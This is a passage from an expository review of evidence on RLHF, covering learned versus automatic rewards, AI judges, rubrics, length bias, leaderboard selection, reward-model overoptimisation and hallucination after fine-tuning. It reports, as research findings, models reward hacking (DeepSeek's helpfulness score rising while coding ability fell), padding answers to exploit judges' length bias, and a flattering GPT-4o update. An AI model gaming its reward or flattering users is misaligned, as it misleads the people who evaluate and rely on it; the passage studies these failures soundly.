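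The results for summaries were worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model to imitate human summaries of news articles, one to raise its ROUGE-L score, and one to do both. Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
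| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Grand Prix, contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the imitation model's summary of the same article.

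But people liked the model trained on both objectives best, so ROUGE was a useful reward as long as something else kept the sentences complete. Imitation did that here, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Other researchers also had some success with automatic rewards. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences of an article to rewrite. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for including important content and following logically from the source. Crowd workers rated both systems above an earlier one on relevance and readability, although the new systems differed from it in more than their rewards. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports a significant gain in human-rated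 relevance from training on other automatic metrics.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation models to score well on BLEURT, a metric fitted to people's ratings of translations. BLEU fell for three of the four language pairs, and for Japanese to English it dropped from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowd workers still found that the new translations left out less of the meaning, though the gains in adequacy were uneven, so translations can improve even when BLEU falls sharply.

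Most of these studies compared an automatic reward with imitation and did not include a model trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues describe an early exception. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on a reward learned from people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred its output to that of a model trained on ROUGE.

### The Reddit experiment

Stiennon and colleagues then tested human feedback on a much larger scale. They used Reddit posts that the poster had summarised under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. Nearly two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

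Labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, most of them written by earlier versions of the models. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how sure they were. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work.

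Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the small RLHF model would beat the large SFT model in about 67% of direct comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. At that size, longer summaries explained about a third of RLHF's lead over SFT.

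Labellers also rated summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger RLHF model beat SFT on all four, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top overall score of 7, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

Reddit posters wrote the reference summaries in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and writing a better summary than the average Reddit user is not very hard. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviews pointed out that such references are usually noisy. Their quality also weakens the comparison with SFT, because the SFT models imitated them, whereas the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of careful judgement by trained labellers. A fairer test would have had labellers spend as many hours writing good summaries for an SFT model to imitate. Stiennon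 and colleagues acknowledged this and said that such a test would have cost too much.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human preferences, changing only the reward. The 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and either ROUGE or a reward model picked the best. Labellers then compared that summary with the poster's own. As the number of summaries grew, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than under any of the reward models. The test involved no reinforcement learning, but the researchers found that PPO and this best-of-N method gave summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same.

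Both the reward models and ROUGE had an advantage in this comparison. The reward models had learned from the same kind of labellers who acted as judges. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference, so it used the poster's own summary of the same post. But this also limited what ROUGE could achieve, because a word-for-word copy of the poster's summary would get a perfect score without being any better than that summary.

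ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by SFT models, but on about 50% of pairs written by the RLHF model, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

The reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the shorter version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

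Training too hard against a learned reward also made the summaries worse. Using an earlier reward model, the team varied the strength of the KL penalty. A little training improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The same happened with ROUGE, but sooner, so the learned reward did better partly because it could be optimised further before the summaries got worse.

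### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also used the Reddit models, without further training, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, given examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
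| SFT on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, which has 11 billion. The SFT model, trained to imitate Reddit summaries, scored slightly below the base model on news. RLHF on the same Reddit posts added 0.84 points to the SFT score. The RLHF model's summaries were also 48 characters longer on average. Judging by how ratings rose with length within each model's own summaries, the extra length explains between a fifth and a half of the gain.

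The RLHF model performed almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that it would have done better with longer summaries, but it wrote too few of them to check this.

The copied opening sentences beat every model, as they had in Ziegler and colleagues' earlier experiment. Part of the reason was length, but the news references were also poor, so nearly matching them is only a modest success. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information not in the article.

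The reward model generalised well to news summaries, although it had never trained on news. When comparing pairs of summaries, the larger version agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). ROUGE predicted the labellers' choices less well.

### Where automatic checks are enough

Summaries are still hard to score by formula, but in 2026 developers can train models on verifiable rewards for much of mathematics and programming, without asking people which answer looks better. The claim that human judgement adds quality now mainly concerns writing, advice and other open-ended work.

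*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the R1 models' reasoning ability to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than to large-scale human annotation. But building a verifier still takes some work. For 7,655 programming contest problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test cases. It then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and, from the rest, selected those that exposed faulty solutions.

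R1-Zero, the model in the series that learned from automatic rewards alone, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In later models, DeepSeek reduced the mixing with another automatic reward, which was higher when a larger share of the words were in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance. No such formula exists for whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek used preferences for that.

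DeepSeek trained R1 with supervised fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general requests and a preference-based reward. The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 before and after the second stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before | R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, chat (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
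| ArenaHard, chat (win rate, %) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| C-SimpleQA, facts in Chinese (%) | 66.4 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The chat scores rose most, by 25.5 and 16.7 points. The preference reward can't explain all the gains, because the same stage included 1,700 steps of training on reasoning problems, which probably explains much of the gain on Codeforces. But an earlier round of reasoning training alone had done little for chat, raising the AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points and lowering the ArenaHard score by 3.8. The preference reward, together with the general requests that came with it, is therefore the most likely cause of most of the later improvement in chat.

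The size of the improvement is less certain, because a version of GPT-4 judged both chat benchmarks. The reward model had also learned from judgements made with ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 was therefore trained towards a standard much like the one used to test it, although DeepSeek had matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers so that R1 could not score higher simply by writing more.

DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. In one run, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. A rule that compares an answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples that people helped create and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It describes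 longer training on such tasks as an open problem.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, made the helpfulness comparisons instead of people. It judged each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek says the reward model is meant to capture human preferences, and some of these may have reached it through DeepSeek-V3's own training. The results support preference rewards in general, but they cannot show whether human labels would have worked better.

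### Labels from an AI judge

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared human and AI labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons, and training is otherwise the same as in RLHF. The two methods brought similar improvements on three text-generation tasks covering summarisation and dialogue. When people compared the resulting models' outputs directly, they chose each about equally often.

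The experiment used older models, but it is still the most direct evidence on whether labels need to come from people. RLAIF worked even when the AI judge was the same model that was about to be trained, so the judge did not have to be more capable than the model it trained. This fits the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Lee and colleagues also used the judge's scores directly as rewards during training, which worked better than the usual method of fitting a separate reward model to its choices.

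People evaluated the finished models in this experiment. A tie would have been much less informative if an AI judge had done this instead. The models could still differ on particular kinds of prompt. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels agreed well with human preferences in some categories but had notable deficiencies in others. An AI judge's preference can also depend on the order in which two answers appear, so DeepSeek shuffled them.

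It is harder to say how much AI feedback still relies on people. A base model is trained on a vast amount of human opinion about what is well written or useful. A chat model that has been through RLHF has also learned from labellers' comparisons, so its judgements partly reflect theirs. GPT-4, which many chat benchmarks use as a judge, is one such model. In the first version of Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback from Anthropic, a model judged which answers were less harmful, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

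AI labels are cheap, and Lambert notes that AI feedback began as a way to speed up experiments by approximating the human part of the process. But collecting more labels does not remove bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. An estimate based on 100 people's choices will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one based on 10,000 choices by about half a point. An AI judge that overstates the preference for A by 5 points will remain 5 points off however many labels it produces, so it may be a good substitute for a survey of 100 people but not for one of 10,000.

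Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. They add that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. This seems sensible where the AI judge's errors are consistent enough for a small sample of human labels to reveal them.

### Rubrics and checklists

Developers have also begun to replace overall preferences with explicit criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a reward built from a list of criteria for each prompt. In its simplest form, it is a weighted average:

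reward = ( w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ )

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. A rubric for a letter of condolence might give 3 points for a specific memory of the dead person, 2 for avoiding clichés and 1 for staying under 200 words. A short letter with a specific memory and a cliché would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A computer can count the words, but a person or a language model has to judge the other two criteria.

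A verifiable reward is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a way to extend the same kind of training to tasks where quality has several parts that no single check covers.

Rubrics also help with verifiable tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also reports an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone.

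A rubric changes where human judgement enters but need not remove it, since somebody has to choose the criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, involve subject-matter experts in that choice. This may use experts' time better than having them compare thousands of answers, because one good criterion can apply to all those answers.

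Stiennon and colleagues' labellers already had something like a rubric in 2020. Their instructions listed six qualities, beginning with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with whether it matched the style, and told them to give more weight to those near the top. But the instructions gave no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another, and labellers learned to do this through practice and feedback. Whoever writes a rubric has to set the weights in advance. If they leave something out, the reward can fail much as ROUGE did, by giving full marks to an answer that is bad in a way nobody listed.

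Researchers could test whether rubrics can replace human comparisons by training copies of the same base model on each, spending equal expert time on both, and having new people judge the results without knowing which method produced them. The question is far from settled. In November 2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL* proposed another way to train on tasks without verifiable answers.

There is strong evidence that a reward learned from human judgement works better than word overlap for summaries, and fairly good evidence that preference rewards improve chat answers in ways that correctness checks do not. This evidence does not support the stronger claim that people must make the comparisons themselves. On tasks with no right answer, the standard of quality must still come from people, but they can supply it through a rubric, a sample of labels or the earlier training of an AI judge.

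## Whether a preferred answer is a better answer

Most of the evidence that RLHF improves quality consists of win rates, which do not show how much better the judge found the preferred answers, or why. Suppose a new model gives slightly friendlier answers than the old one to 70 questions out of 100 and dangerously wrong answers to the other 30. A judge who catches every mistake gives the new model a win rate of 70%, though most users would be better off with the old one. If the judge likes the new model's tone and misses half of its mistakes, the win rate rises to 85%.

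The difference between a preferred answer and a better one hardly matters for some tasks, such as writing jokes, where being better mostly means being preferred. It matters more for qualities that take effort to check, such as accuracy, because judges may go by confidence, length or formatting instead.

### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single quality score reflects particular errors. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while false statements and details that contradicted the user's request lowered it much less.

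In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
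| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in normal ones, whereas the researchers found more. The crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in normal answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones (2.2% against 24.6%). The researchers were not neutral, and their percentages imply that they checked only 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so assertive answers may not contain more errors than normal ones. But the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is too large for the small sample to explain.

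Haste probably explains part of it. The instructions asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay rates imply they typically spent under three minutes on each pair of answers. General impressions also mattered. Crowdworkers marked an answer as less factual when the researchers showed it with the wrong question, although its facts were no less true. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, a study of crowdworkers, experts and language models, also reports a bias in ratings of answers with factual errors.

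Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of quality rose with ratings of assertiveness (the correlation was 0.68), so training on such ratings could make a model more assertive. There is little direct evidence that it does. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the researchers call this result preliminary. The two also differ in base model and training data, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

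### Longer answers

RLHF tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

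One study sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, rewards should have risen within the groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, before → after (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
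| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers generated before training were as long as those generated after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. More surprisingly, the resulting models won about as often as those from ordinary PPO. But the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to add detail to reach the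 target. If so, the extra length brought some real improvement, but the reward model added very little beyond what a length target could achieve.

Language models judged the answers in this experiment in place of human annotators. They may have had a length bias, and the reward models certainly had one. When the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A form of data augmentation worked better, roughly halving the correlation between reward and length without reducing accuracy.

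### Correcting the leaderboards

Public leaderboards have the same problem, and their designers have tried to correct for it. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length can easily sway the result. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

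Their correction adds length to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ( skill of A − skill of B + γ × length difference )

A regression estimates the skills and γ from past comparisons, and setting the length difference to zero then gives the corrected win rate. In an invented example where γ is 0.8 and the length difference is 0.5, a model with no advantage in skill would win 60% of the time. The correction would lower that to 50%.

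After the correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Three open models tuned on preferences lost between 2.4 and 4.9 points, and Dubois and colleagues think such models may have exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. But RLHF does not always produce long answers. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, wrote answers a third shorter than the baseline's, and the correction raised its win rate from 23.6% to 38.1%.

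Chatbot Arena relies on votes from people, but its results also depended on style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, later developed a similar control for sentiment.

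These corrections can also remove real differences in quality. Explaining each step makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and often better, and the regression may treat the improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to separate the effects of length and quality.

The share of RLHF's benefit that remains after correcting for length depends on the task. On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, the larger model kept about two-thirds of its lead over SFT. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, about half of the reward gain remained on technical questions, a quarter on conversations and almost none on WebGPT. The leaderboards cannot provide a comparable figure because they rank finished models that differ in many ways besides RLHF.

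### Choosing the best score

Companies can also climb a leaderboard by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many models privately and publish only one. It counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Scores vary by chance, so the highest of several will usually overstate a model's quality. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error and gives the higher entry an expected win rate of 52%, but a company free to choose would publish the higher score. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

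It is unclear how much a company gains by entering many variants. Singh and colleagues report two estimates from simulations, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena disputes the higher figure and says the team also undercounted open models. It adds that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, that does not answer the main objection, because the company can see all the scores before choosing which model to release.

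Access to Arena's data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a supervised training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclosed. Their experiment did not involve RLHF, but it shows that a model can score much higher with one kind of judge without improving much in general.

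### Overoptimisation

Picking the highest of many leaderboard scores is a form of best-of-N selection, with the leaderboard in place of a reward model. In both cases, stronger selection on an imperfect score also selects more for the score's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. They then used a proxy either to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and scored the results with the gold model. With more optimisation, the proxy's score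 kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Quality is the gain over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Broadly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

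With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, best-of-N gives a quality of d(1 − 0.3d). Quality peaks at d = 1.67 (a KL of 2.78), which best-of-N reaches at about N = 43.

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from four answers gives nearly three-quarters of the maximum gain, and choosing from 1,000 gives only slightly more. If a better reward model halved β, the maximum gain would double, but reaching it would require choosing from about 180,000 answers.

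Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did have a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data brought a substantial benefit, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. A larger language model started with higher quality and gained less, but peaked at almost the same KL.

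The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given KL distance from that point, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. KL distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance than best-of-N for the same improvement.

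Gao and colleagues suggest two causes for the pattern. Some of the proxy's errors are random noise, and selecting on noise wastes effort without making answers worse. The fall in quality probably comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

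Fresh comparisons should therefore help, because they train the reward model on the kinds of answers it now has to score. If a developer splits training into k rounds with new labels in each, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it measures quality with a gold model trained on labellers' choices, rather than with people's own judgements. If the labellers had trusted confident mistakes, the gold model would probably score such mistakes highly. The curves show only how far a proxy can drift from its labels. If those labels differ from what people need, true quality could start to fall while the gold score was still rising.

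### What newer experiments add

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

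Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The smaller of the two sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The returns from more data diminish quickly. In this simple form of the rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

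Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted far worse. They increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than reinforcement learning, and they used no human labels.

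### Who does the judging

Unlike a gold model, which always ranks the same two answers the same way, human labellers sometimes disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and labellers decided independently, this rate would imply that each sided with the majority about 84% of the time. Even a model whose answers the majority always preferred would then have a win rate of only 84%. Win rates can therefore understate a real advantage when labellers disagree, though they can also show a false one when labellers share a bias.

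*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines how far experts agree when they rate AI answers. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They had detailed instructions, which they practised applying in a 90-minute session, and gave each answer eight scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

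The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor, and here they ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. According to the abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in the detailed results it was marginally greater on answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

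Agreement was lowest on whether the answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 because the answers did not remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores gives a result that reflects neither standard.

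The study probably exaggerates the problem for RLHF. Three people are a small sample, and the measure counts differences in general strictness as disagreement. The correlation also falls when the answers are all of similar quality. RLHF normally uses comparisons, which remove the effect of strictness because a strict and a lenient psychiatrist can still prefer the same answer. But comparisons would not settle a dispute about what a good answer should contain. The shared instructions didn't settle it either, so rubric rewards could have the same problem. Expertise helps most when the question has an answer that experts can check.

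Many experiments use simulated judges because they cost less than people. In robotics, for example, Kharyal and colleagues used simulated ratings for much of their work and added a study with real people on two tasks. Simulated judges are consistent, but not necessarily accurate. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

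Language-model judges also tend to favour their own answers. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge. Yet all three judges they tried ranked five models in the same order. A language-model judge may therefore be good enough to rank models that differ a lot, but the win rates depend heavily on which judge is used.

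### Beyond the rating session

A better test would follow up on a chosen answer by checking whether the program runs, whether the user finishes the task, or whether an expert who doesn't know where the answer came from finds it correct. Automatic tests of code provide some of this evidence, and the results are mixed. Programming scores rose after RLHF at Anthropic but fell in one of DeepSeek's runs with a preference reward.

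Checking answers for errors can also change how we interpret a preference for them. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study did not compare models with and without RLHF, so it is evidence about how people judge answers rather than about the effects of RLHF.

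Product data can cover far more people over a much longer period than a rating session, but they are easy to misread. Users may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had looked good to the users who tried it. A programmer may accept a suggested line of code and delete it an hour later. The most informative trial would randomly assign users to a model from before or after training on feedback, then count the tasks they completed and the code they still used weeks later.

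## Whether factual errors fall

Tests that check answers against a source or a known fact give conflicting results on whether RLHF reduces errors, partly because what counts as an error varies from test to test.

Suppose a model summarises a news report about a closed bridge. If the summary gives May as the reopening date and the report gives no date, the report does not support the statement, even if the bridge does reopen in May. If the report gives the wrong year of construction and the summary repeats it, the statement is supported but false. If the model states dates as certain but only 60% of those dates are right, it is overconfident. A summary that leaves out a new weight limit could mislead a lorry driver even if every statement in it is true.

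RLHF has a mixed record on reducing statements that a given text does not support. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated RLHF summaries as more accurate than SFT summaries, but InstructGPT made things up more often than its SFT counterpart. Labellers can check such statements against the source. False statements about the world are harder to catch, but there is a well-known argument that reinforcement learning should reduce them.

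### Why imitation might teach invention

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in a 2023 talk, which the technology site The Decoder summarised. He treated a language model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as training in how to use it. Suppose an example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from its store. Another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. The answer is correct, but a model that has never come across it learns to produce a title whether or not it has one stored. The people who write the examples cannot easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

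Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that invented answers are usually wrong, so a model trained by reinforcement learning scores better in the long run if it relies on facts it has or abstains. Goldberg applied this only to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. When the user supplies a text, a correct example never requires a fact the model lacks, so training the model to imitate such examples works well.

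A reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT model made things up less often than the models trained with RLHF. Those figures came from tasks where the input supplied the facts, which the argument does not cover. Another reader objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might simply add *Solo* to what the model knows. Goldberg had already accepted that memorising one film title does no harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and from this one it would learn to answer without knowing.

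He also argued that reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it, so a developer may first have to teach the phrase by imitation. The model may then overuse it. He suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a much lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a mistake, but warned that the balance would be hard to get right.

### What happens when a model trains on unfamiliar facts

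Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of the argument, about imitation. They asked a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family each of a large set of factual questions 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

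The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes through the data it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

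K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. For such a dataset, accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

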